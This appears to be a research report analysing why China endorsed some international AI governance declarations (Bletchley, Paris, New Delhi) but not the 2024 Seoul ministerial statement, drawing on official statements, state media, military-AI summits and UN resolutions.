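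One Chinese participant, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, argued for something close to the ministers' plan. He told the safety session that governments should agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate. He also wanted a testing network that covered every main centre of frontier development, and shared responses for when a model crosses a threshold. His proposals were in some respects stricter than what the ministers adopted. Tse spoke for an independent organisation, so his remarks don't indicate Beijing's position, but they do show that the hosts let a Chinese speaker argue for thresholds in the session where the ministers were discussing them.

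### China alone among the governments present

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published both a list of 19 governments at the ministers' session and a list of the adopters. Side by side they look like this:

| | Adopted the ministerial statement | Did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| On Japan's list of governments present | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States | China |
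| Not on Japan's list | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | Brazil and Ireland, among the countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration |

Eighteen of the 19 governments adopted the statement, but the ministry listed only "main participants". It left out Italy, which is on the UK government's list, and it could also have left out another country that attended without adopting the statement. However, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that senior officials from 28 countries took part in the talks, which matches the 27 adopters plus China.

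That article is less reliable on this point, however, because it also wrongly reports that China signed the ministerial statement. The preamble of the AI Seoul Summit's statement lists the ministers' countries, and China is not among them. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, noted the same day that China had taken part in the talks without signing. The error may have come from confusion with the companies' separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign in Seoul.

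Nine adopters are missing from Japan's list. Some may have sent an ambassador whom the Japanese did not count as a main participant, and others may have sent nobody. Either way, endorsing the Seoul text took little diplomatic effort, and a government with officials in the room could have done it.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, 25 adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, while Mexico and New Zealand adopted it without having endorsed the Bletchley declaration. The 25 included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China's Global AI Governance Initiative promises developing countries a larger say in how the world governs AI. The developing countries that attended in Seoul adopted the statement, so if China stayed out on their behalf, they saw their interests differently.

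None of these seven countries had been at the leaders' session either. Nor had 17 of the 27 adopters, including Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands, but they still endorsed the ministers' text a day later. China's case differed in one respect, since a British deputy prime minister had said on television that its presence might be inappropriate.

### China's delegate in Seoul

Wu's role at Bletchley is well documented, but public accounts of the Seoul summit do not name China's representative. The British list gives governments but not their delegates. The Japanese record names Japan's own representative and a German state secretary, but no one from China. Nam refers to a "ranking official", which is too vague to identify the person. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), published in the state's English-language newspaper China Daily, mentions Zhipu AI but no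 Chinese official. It reports the leaders' declaration and the company commitments but not the ministers' statement. Yang's article is consistent with two explanations: Beijing may have sent someone junior, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to a text it had not joined.

If China sent an official too junior to endorse the statement, that was more likely the result of a decision in Beijing not to endorse it than the reason China did not. Governments settle such matters in their capitals beforehand, as the European Commission's consultations two weeks before the summit show. Delegates' ranks also varied. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, describe the second day as a meeting of "digital ministers and ambassadors", and Japan adopted the statement although it sent a parliamentary vice-minister.

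It is unknown whether China had any part in drafting the ministers' text. According to The Asia Business Daily, a Korean adviser said at the 20 May briefing that participating countries were still consulting on wording, but he was talking about the leaders' declaration. The hosts would normally have sent the ministers' draft to every government invited to that session, including China. Attendance lists show that Chinese officials were present on 22 May, but not what they had received in advance, what changes they had asked for or what instructions they had.

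### Paris: a vice-premier among heads of state

In February 2025 China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, to the Paris summit as Xi Jinping's "special representative". As a Politburo member, Zhang is one of the Communist Party's top 24 officials, but he is not on its seven-member Standing Committee. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* calls his attendance a significant elevation from the vice-minister sent to Bletchley.

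The higher rank was partly due to the event itself. Several dozen heads of state came to Paris, India's prime minister co-chaired the summit and the United States sent its vice president, so a Chinese vice-minister would have looked like a slight to Macron. Bletchley's first day had been mostly for ministers. Rank is therefore a rough measure of how much Beijing cared about AI, and a better one of how much it cared about the host and the other guests. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who went to several side events, describes the Chinese government delegation as high-level but "quite low-key".

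Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks were more visible. At a side event they announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network they present as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes.

Accounts of the Paris summit mention no separate leaders' session for like-minded countries. China endorsed the main statement alongside the EU, Japan and Singapore, which had all been in the smaller group in Seoul. China was evidently willing to be listed with them when they had not first met without it, though the Paris text also committed China to much less.

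Sources differ on the number of endorsers. The Canadian list has 60, made up of 58 countries and two regional bodies, while CSIS counts 61. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* gives 60 countries. China's ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, wrote of "over 60 countries and international organizations" in a social media post, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025). Most of the disagreement is over whether to count the regional bodies as countries, and a late addition would explain the 61st endorser.

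The number of countries that did not endorse is more useful for judging China's choice in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily reports participants from 87 countries in Paris, and Caroli reports more than 100. Since 58 countries endorsed, at least 29 had people at the summit but did not endorse. Some may have been represented only by a company or a university. Even so, not endorsing was fairly common in Paris but conspicuous in Seoul.

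### Why Britain and the United States declined

The US and UK were among those that refused to sign the Paris declaration, and their refusals made headlines. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI must remain free of ideological bias. He complained at length about European rules on online platforms and data privacy. He also warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, in an apparent reference to China, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW.

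The Paris statement imposes no regulation and does not include the European laws that Vance attacked. The more specific American objections, such as the one to multilateralism, come from press reports that Caroli summarises. So even a vice president's speech explaining his country's position can leave it unclear which sentence of the statement his government could not accept.

The British government said less and wanted nearly the opposite, a text that went further on global governance and national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to endorse the text because it was vague and unambitious.

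A government could decline to endorse the Paris declaration because it disliked international rules or because it wanted firmer ones, and the list of endorsers doesn't show which. The same is true of the Seoul ministers' statement. It would be surprising if Beijing had found that statement too weak, but its absence from the list doesn't rule this out.

The United States and Britain had both endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit. The Bletchley Declaration is the only main statement from the first three summits that China, the United States and Britain all endorsed. Hallam writes that China's endorsement in Paris surprised some observers, which is a little odd because China had accepted the much more alarming Bletchley text in 2023.

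### Could China have joined later?

New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration shows that the hosts accepted latecomers. The company commitments from Seoul also stayed open. According to Geopolitechs, two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed them shortly before the Paris summit, and the organisers updated the list on their website without announcing it. Beijing could very probably have endorsed the ministers' statement late as well.

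There is no sign that China endorsed the Seoul statement later. The UK government's list of signatories and the total given by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources both date from the week of the summit, so they would not show a later endorsement, and the quiet addition of MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul company commitments shows that a new name can go unnoticed for a while. A government's endorsement would be harder to miss, because Britain and South Korea would have had every reason to publicise it. Concordia AI, which by early 2025 counted three Chinese companies behind the commitments, reported no such step by the Chinese state. If Beijing had stayed out only because its delegate lacked instructions that day, it had months to endorse the statement afterwards.

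## What Beijing said about each summit

Beijing apparently never explained why it had stayed out of the Seoul statement. Chinese officials said a good deal about Bletchley and Paris, but more about China's own proposals than about the declarations it had endorsed.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley

Before the summit, China Daily reported, citing state television, that Wu would promote the Global AI Governance Initiative and convey the concerns of the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. He did both at the summit.

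Wu told the opening session that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", according to the official translation quoted by Coulter, Sandle and James for Reuters. He asked governments to share their knowledge of AI and release the technology on open-source terms. He also offered China's help in building an "international mechanism" and a governance framework with broad consensus, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). The United States had just announced new limits on sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, so Wu's call for equal rights and open technology addressed a practical concern for China.

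Wu also called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said AI must always remain "under human control", according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) by RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The Seoul ministers took up both subjects six months later. Beijing therefore had no objection in principle to risk-based testing or to concern about control. But in the passages that reporters quoted, Wu didn't say who should do the testing. Chinese regulators could have met his demand by testing Chinese models on their own, without the shared datasets and common guidelines the Seoul ministers had in mind.

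Xinhua published an official summary on the first day. It does not mention the Bletchley Declaration, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Its main reference to danger is a general call to strengthen "technology risk management and control". The rest covers the representation of developing countries, the equal importance of development and security, and several of Xi's global initiatives.

Much of the readout is copied from the initiative. The delegation's sentence calling AI governance a matter for the fate of all humanity, and a common task for every country, is word for word the same in Xinhua's Chinese wording, carried by the news site Huanqiu, and in the Chinese text of the initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The match is easy to miss in English because Xinhua wrote of humanity's "fate", while the translation on the website of China's Ministry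 of Commerce has "future".

Nine days after the summit ended, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, wrote an article for The Times, which the foreign ministry reproduced as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). He called AI a "double-edged sword" and went through the initiative's proposals one by one. He mentioned the Bletchley Park summit but not the declaration China had endorsed there. Xinhua may have filed its readout too early to cover the declaration, but timing does not explain Zheng's omission, and the British public was the audience most likely to welcome a reminder that China had joined.

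### How Chinese media described the danger

Chinese officials did not repeat the word "catastrophic" in these remarks, but it appeared in the Chinese press the day after the declaration. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, opened by reporting that China and others had signed a text on AI's "catastrophic risk to humanity". The reporters cited the Guardian for the signing and may have taken the phrase from it too.

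The word "catastrophic" also appeared in Chinese. *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), which Huanqiu republished from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, begins with 28 countries and the EU agreeing that AI poses a potential "灾难性风险" (catastrophic risk) to humanity. The article also describes the declaration as a response to fears that future models could threaten human survival. This is stronger than the declaration's own wording, which does not mention extinction.

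Other outlets were milder. *AI Global Summit* (2023), in the science ministry's newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises the declaration's passage on frontier models but leaves out catastrophe and control. The word "catastrophic" appears only in a quotation from Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, who wanted China "on board" for such risks. Naderi's *Bletchley Declaration* (2023), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, likewise treats "existential risks" as a European concern.

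The oddest account of loss of control appeared in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times. Cui and Chen (2023) asked in their headline, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, whether the declaration could prevent a mutiny by intelligent machines. They translated the declaration's "unintended issues of control" as "无意识控制", roughly "unconscious control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained this to them as hallucination, the tendency of models to produce convincing falsehoods. As an example of mutiny, they cited the death of a South Korean worker killed by an industrial robot that had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

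Neither example has much to do with a model that works against human intent and resists correction. One garbled article shows how broadly the Bletchley wording could be interpreted, though it isn't good evidence of what Chinese diplomats understood. The Seoul statement could not have been taken to mean hallucination, because ministers wrote of models that deceive people and copy themselves.

Some Chinese publications printed the catastrophic language. Beijing controls its media closely enough to have kept the phrase from domestic readers, so it evidently didn't mind them knowing what it had endorsed. Officials still preferred to say that people must keep control of AI, without describing what would happen if they failed.

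### No known explanation for Seoul

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin took questions at regular press conferences on all four days from the opening of the AI Seoul Summit to the end of that week. The ministry's published transcripts do not mention the summit.

AI came up once at the foreign ministry's press conferences of 21 to 24 May 2024. On 21 May, a Bloomberg reporter asked about the AI talks that China and the United States had held in Geneva the week before. Wang replied that China put "equal emphasis on development and security" and was ready for "communication on risk mitigation" with the Americans. Nobody raised AI on 22 May, the day the ministers adopted their statement. On 23 May, Wang announced that Premier Li Qiang would travel to Seoul that weekend to meet the leaders of Japan and South Korea. Reporters asked about Li's trip, but not about the AI summit that had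 ended in the same city the day before. The summit did not come up on 24 May either.

Reporters had bigger news to cover, as Taiwan had inaugurated a new president on 20 May and China began military drills around the island on 23 May. Both subjects came up repeatedly.

This silence may not mean much, since the ministry was just as quiet about a declaration that China had endorsed. At its press conference on 2 November 2023, the day after China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, nobody asked about that summit either, and Wang did not bring it up. The ministry did discuss a summit on military AI in September 2024. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports a spokeswoman's account of China's part in it.

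The science ministry, which had represented China at Bletchley, would have been a natural source for an explanation of Seoul. If it published one in Chinese, the foreign reports that noticed China's absence from the list did not pick it up. The Korean hosts had explained beforehand why China was not at the leaders' session, but no comment from them on China's decision about the ministers' statement has come to light. A Yonhap caption in Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) describes the statement as backed by "28 countries and international organizations". Bletchley also had 28 countries, so a casual reader could have assumed they were the same ones.

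Little can be inferred from Beijing's silence. It is slight evidence that China was not staying out as a public protest, because governments that do so usually state their objection, as Vance did for the United States in Paris. Beijing also had a reason not to criticise the summit, whatever it thought of the text, because its premier was about to visit South Korea, which had hosted it. Officials would have kept quiet whether they disliked the risk thresholds or had run out of time to get approval from other ministries.

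### Paris and the American refusal

Beijing said more about Paris. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China hoped to build consensus there and promote the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to CGTN (2025). He also invited countries to that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The summit statement, which China endorsed four days later, mentions both the compact and the conference.

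Lin's remarks come closest to giving a reason in advance for any of the three choices. In the remarks CGTN reported, he did not promise that China would endorse anything, and he may already have known what the draft contained. But he said what China wanted from the summit before its outcome was certain, and China got it.

Zhang Guoqing spoke in Paris on 10 February. Xinhua's *Chinese Vice-Premier* (2025) leads with his offer to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share AI's achievements, and so build "a community with a shared future for mankind". That phrase is one of Xi's best-known slogans, and Wu's delegation had used a shorter form of it at Bletchley.

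State media then used the American refusal to China's advantage. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) named China as a signatory in its first sentence, reported that the United States "refused to sign", and contrasted Vance's attack on regulation with Macron's call for global rules. CGTN ran nearly identical sentences. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), on the front page of China Daily's global edition, cited analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's initiative "greater relevance".

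Xinhua's report does not mention that Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain wanted a stronger text, which does not fit a story about a cooperative China and an obstructive West. But *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), published in Science and Technology Daily a few weeks later, named both countries.

All this coverage appeared after the endorsement. It shows that Beijing saw an advantage in having endorsed a text that Washington rejected, but not that Beijing endorsed it to gain that advantage.

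Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who took part in side events in Paris, was more informative. On a panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, she explained why China had no AI safety institute of the usual kind. According to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, she said that several ministries, institutions and companies worked on AI safety, and that a network let all of them take part. This network was CnAISDA, which had government support. She added that China had attended Bletchley and had followed other countries' institutes ever since. She did not mention Seoul in that answer.

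Fu presented the foreign institutes as colleagues, which makes it a little less likely that Beijing stayed out of the Seoul statement because it disliked state-backed testing bodies in principle. This evidence is limited because she no longer spoke for the government, and by then China had a counterpart body to promote, which it had lacked in May 2024.

### The objection to "small circles"

In statements from 2023 to 2026, China repeatedly complained that Western governments form exclusive groups and then try to set the terms for everyone else. Xi's initiative includes this complaint, and Zheng repeated it in The Times, where he opposed the use of "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from advancing AI".

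Chinese commentators made the same complaint about the Bletchley summit itself. After Dowden said that China might not belong in some sessions, Global Times quoted Qin An, a cybersecurity expert, who accused the like-minded countries of forming a "small circle" of American allies against China. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had attended the summit, was milder, telling Cui and Chen that the next meeting should invite at least 40 countries and that only the UN could govern AI in a fully inclusive way. Beijing Review, a state magazine, raised the separate concern that Western nations might write global AI rules aimed at China.

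After the Paris summit, Fu (2025) complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms" when the world most needed to cooperate. Her remark appears in *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*, the Tsinghua centre's presentation of her speech.

The most recent instance, from November 2026, concerns the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States adopted with nine participants in Pax Silica. Pax Silica is a group on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025 (Ahn 2026, *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit*). Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli's article in Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It calls the result a blockade of the AI supply chain and argues that a few countries cannot define how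 the world governs AI.

The San Francisco Declaration fits Beijing's earlier complaint better than the Seoul statement does. According to the newspaper, the declaration's signatories want to cut China out of the supply chain, which is close to what Xi's initiative condemned in 2023. The Seoul ministers had invited China and proposed to test models for dangerous capabilities. No Chinese official is on record using the phrase "small circle" to describe the Seoul statement.

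China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration despite the complaint about exclusive groups. Global Times welcomed the declaration and attacked the like-minded sessions in the same article. If resentment of exclusive groups explains China's choice in Seoul, something must have made it matter more there. The order of the meetings may be one reason, but this is inferred from the timetable.

### Set phrases and changes of emphasis

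The table compares what Chinese officials and state media said about the three summits.

| Theme | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Equal rights to AI; a larger voice for developing countries | No known statement | Promote development and share AI's achievements |
| Safety | Testing by risk level; AI under human control | Nothing on the summit; readiness to discuss risk with the United States | "Safeguard security" |
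| Catastrophic risk | In some state media, but not in the officials' remarks reported here | No known statement | Not in the officials' remarks reported here |
| Preferred forum | An international mechanism open to all | No known statement | The UN's Global Digital Compact; WAIC |
| The text itself | Missing from Xinhua's readout; welcomed by Global Times | China Daily left out the ministers' statement | Xinhua summarised its priorities |
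| Other governments | Complaints about the like-minded sessions | No known statement | Contrast with the American refusal |

Chinese officials say much the same thing about AI at different international meetings. Xi's October 2023 initiative calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" and for open, fair governance reached through dialogue. Wu's delegation used almost the same words at Bletchley, and the foreign ministry used them again for the military summit in September 2024. Wording that fits a safety summit, a development summit and a meeting about weapons is weak evidence of what Beijing thought of any one of them.

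Officials also adjust their message to the audience. CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023) describes China as taking part "as a developing country". In The Times, Zheng called China "an advanced AI power". Both descriptions are defensible, but the first appeals to governments that want a fairer share of AI, and the second to British readers wondering whether China mattered.

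Different parts of the Chinese state may also want different things. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, points to competition between ministries over AI diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had released the initiative, but the science ministry went to Bletchley. That ministry does not handle model testing or certification, so other officials would have to build the testing system Wu called for.

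China's public statements put more emphasis on the UN after Bletchley. The Bletchley readout does not name the UN, and the initiative had only supported discussions within the UN about a new institution. By September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted a governance mechanism "within the framework of the United Nations" and announced a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lin again put the UN first before Paris. Chinese officials were therefore already asking for a UN role and help with AI capacity when they received the French text, which included both.

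Timing and the hosts' agendas explain part of that change. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact only in September 2024, so Wu could not have cited it at Bletchley, and officials tend to talk about whatever the host has chosen to discuss. Wu's Bletchley speech is better evidence because he used a good part of it to ask for equal access to frontier models, even though Britain had called the meeting to discuss their dangers.

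## China's choices on other AI declarations and talks

The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits are too few to show what determined China's choices, but China faced similar choices elsewhere. Between 2023 and 2026 it decided whether to endorse declarations on military AI, an American resolution at the UN General Assembly and a fourth summit declaration in New Delhi. It also negotiated with France and the United States and drafted its own texts. Some of these cases resemble a summit declaration in most respects but differ in the drafter or the forum, although none fully isolates the effect of a single factor.

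### Military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with the use of AI in war. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first one in The Hague in February 2023. China, the United States and more than 50 other countries endorsed its Call to Action, a short, general text on using military AI responsibly and in line with international law. At the same summit, the United States presented its own political declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries have joined it, but China has not.

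The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, less than four months after the AI summit there. South Korea and Britain, which had hosted the May summit, co-hosted this one with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Nearly 100 countries were involved, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report. About 60 of them endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action. China took part but did not endorse it, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment.

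AFP quoted a passage on the need to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". Readers of the headline could think that China wanted to let AI control nuclear weapons. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) traces this understanding to the two governments' AI talks in May.

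In the Lima statement in November, Beijing agreed with one partner on roughly the same principle of human control over nuclear weapons that it had not endorsed alongside dozens of countries in September. That principle was therefore probably not the reason it did not endorse the Blueprint. Beijing more likely objected to other clauses, or to the forum and the countries behind it.

The two commitments differ, though. "All actions" could include the early-warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform a leader's choice, while Xi and Biden referred only to the decision itself. A government that wanted AI in its early-warning network could accept the Lima wording and still object to the Blueprint's. It is also unclear whether the final Blueprint kept the clause AFP quoted that day. If the drafters cut it, China stayed out of a text that had no such commitment, and its choice is even weaker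 evidence of its views on nuclear control.

In Lima, Xi also got the same promise from the president of the United States in a text the two had agreed directly, which the Blueprint could not provide. The Blueprint left out Russia, one of the two largest nuclear powers, because the hosts of the Seoul meeting had not invited it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, proposed in May 2026 that China and the United States extend their understanding to Russia, Britain and France and take it to the UN, according to Concordia AI.

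Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that China and the United States both declined. China's refusal is therefore poor evidence of a specifically Chinese objection to Western drafts.

The first two military summits match Bletchley and Seoul quite closely. In each series, China endorsed a general first text but not the more detailed second one, which was adopted in Seoul at a meeting that Britain co-hosted. This supports the view that detailed commitments bother Beijing more than alarming subjects do. It is also consistent with Beijing being willing to attend the start of a process but not wanting to follow the direction the hosts chose.

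### An American draft at the United Nations

On 21 March 2024, two months before the Seoul AI summit, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI. The United States had drafted it and led the negotiations. The Associated Press reported at the time that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so China could have let it pass without co-sponsoring it.

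The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and covers only civilian uses. It does not mention catastrophic risk. It refers to human rights law and encourages governments to develop internationally compatible ways of testing AI systems and reducing their risks before deployment. The Seoul ministers had similar aims but added thresholds, a role for AI safety institutes and a target date.

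China co-sponsored the American resolution in the spring of 2024, so its choice in Seoul can't be explained by a refusal at that time to put its name to an AI text drafted by Washington. The co-sponsorship also makes it less likely that China objected in Seoul to the general idea of compatible testing. But the resolution was both negotiated at the UN and mildly worded, and this case alone doesn't show which mattered more to China. China also took part in the UN negotiations as a full member, while its role in drafting the Seoul statement, if any, is unknown.

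China then proposed its own resolution, 78/311, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution is mainly about access to AI for developing countries. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which is clearly relevant to American export controls.

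China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, and the United States supported China's in July. Beijing may have co-sponsored the American text partly to win that support, and if so, the wording of the text mattered less to its decision than the support it hoped to get. There is no public evidence of a bargain.

### Paris and Geneva in May 2024

Beijing also discussed AI with Western governments in the weeks before the Seoul summit. On 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France, the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. They supported safe and trustworthy AI and a role for the UN, referred to the summit that France would host in 2025, and discussed risk in general terms. When China endorsed the Paris declaration, it had therefore been in contact with France for at least nine months and already knew the French approach to AI governance.

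Eight days later, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. They published no joint text, and the Chinese side used the meeting partly to protest American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Concordia AI, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

Chinese diplomats were evidently free to discuss AI risk in May 2024, even with the United States in Geneva. That makes it harder to argue that Beijing avoided the subject itself in Seoul. It doesn't show how much detail China would have accepted in writing, because the text China wrote with France was mild and the Geneva talks produced no text to endorse.

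### New Delhi: a declaration without the word "risk"

In Paris, China endorsed a statement that the United States rejected, and Chinese state media emphasized the contrast. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, so China was willing to endorse a broad text on development even when doing so did not set it apart from the United States.

The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention catastrophic risk, although the summit series began with a meeting on that subject. The words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in it. The nearest passage is in a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

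The declaration also requires very little of its participants. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The participants "recognize" or "take note of" a series of platforms, guides and principles, and promise to respect national sovereignty as they work together. One platform, the Trusted AI Commons, collects tools, benchmarks and best practices that everyone can use and "adapt to their contexts".

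China endorsed a text that welcomes shared benchmarks, so it doesn't object to all shared technical resources. But the New Delhi platform is open to everyone and lets each country decide what to do with it, whereas the Seoul ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and wanted compatible testing methods.

The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the UN or human rights either. China endorsed it even though Chinese officials had spent two years calling for a central UN role. China therefore wants a UN role but doesn't make it a condition of endorsement, at least when a declaration commits it to so little.

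The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel. Since the text was acceptable to all four, China probably endorsed it without much deliberation, and its endorsement is less informative than its absence would have been.

### How China describes the danger in its own texts

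Chinese-drafted texts show which risk language Beijing chooses when no other government controls the wording. The two most relevant came out of WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai. In July 2025, the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the plan's safety provisions, none of which mentions loss of control or catastrophic harm.

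The plan is more ambitious about practical cooperation. It proposes risk assessments, emergency response, a global framework for sharing threat information, and shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. It also calls for more research into making AI systems interpretable, so that people can work out why they behave as they do.

Fourteen months after staying out of the Seoul ministers' statement, China hosted the release of a plan that included mutually recognised testing, which goes at least as far as the ministers' aim of compatible methods. Beijing may have changed its mind, or it may have objected all along to who would run the testing. The plan does not make clear which, and Concordia AI doubts how much it will achieve. The conference issued the plan, not the central government directly, and no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

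The chair's statement from the July 2026 conference says more about frontier models. The first pages of the official English version, Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), introduce the challenges of AI as "questions about technology ethics, data security and regulatory frameworks". The safety points come later in the statement. The full Chinese text is in *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026) from 凤凰网, the news site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

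| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025, as Concordia AI lists its safety provisions | Chair's statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No extreme harm named | "系统性风险" (systemic risk); threats to finance, electricity, communications and transport |
| Human control | "unintended issues of control" | Not listed | AI must always remain under human control |
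| Frontier models | The main subject | Not listed | Leading companies should develop AI prudently, add necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely |
| Misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Systems for tracing misuse | Terrorists, extremists and organised criminals |
| Testing | Mainly the developers' responsibility | Shared platforms for mutually recognised tests | Technical monitoring, early warning and mutual recognition of standards |

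The strongest phrase in the 2026 statement is "systemic risk". It follows a passage on cyberattacks and infrastructure, so it probably refers to failures that spread through an economy. A collapse of the power grid and the banks would be serious, but the phrase is still much weaker than "灾难性" (catastrophic). The statement does not use that term or "失控" (loss of control).

The phrase about human control comes from Xi's 2023 initiative. It states a goal but, unlike the Seoul statement, does not describe how people might fail to achieve it.

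The 2026 statement comes closer to addressing loss of control in its point on AI agents. It calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and do, records that let people trace their actions, and warnings about risk. These measures would help prevent loss of control, even if the drafters used another term for it.

The 2026 statement asks the world's leading AI companies to be careful with frontier models, and it proposes international mechanisms for managing crises and responding to emergencies. Xi's 2023 initiative did not treat frontier models as a separate class. China's language on AI risk has become more specific over these three years, but it has not adopted Bletchley's vocabulary.

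Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control in the same month, so Beijing does not treat the words missing from the chair's statement as taboo. The statement was meant instead to summarize a conference that drew guests from more than 100 countries and emphasized the needs of developing countries. The chair alone issued it, with no list of endorsing countries, so it shows what China was ready to publish but not what other governments would accept.

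At the same gathering, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. Its stated aims include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", but the chair's statement emphasizes helping developing countries catch up. Membership is open to all countries. Unlike the summit declarations, the agreement commits China and the other signatories to creating a permanent body, and China chose both its subject and the city where it was signed.

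### Talks with the United States in 2026

The two-year break in talks on AI between America and China ended in May 2026. During President Donald Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. China's official announcement gave no details of its agenda. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to have a broader aim in mind when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

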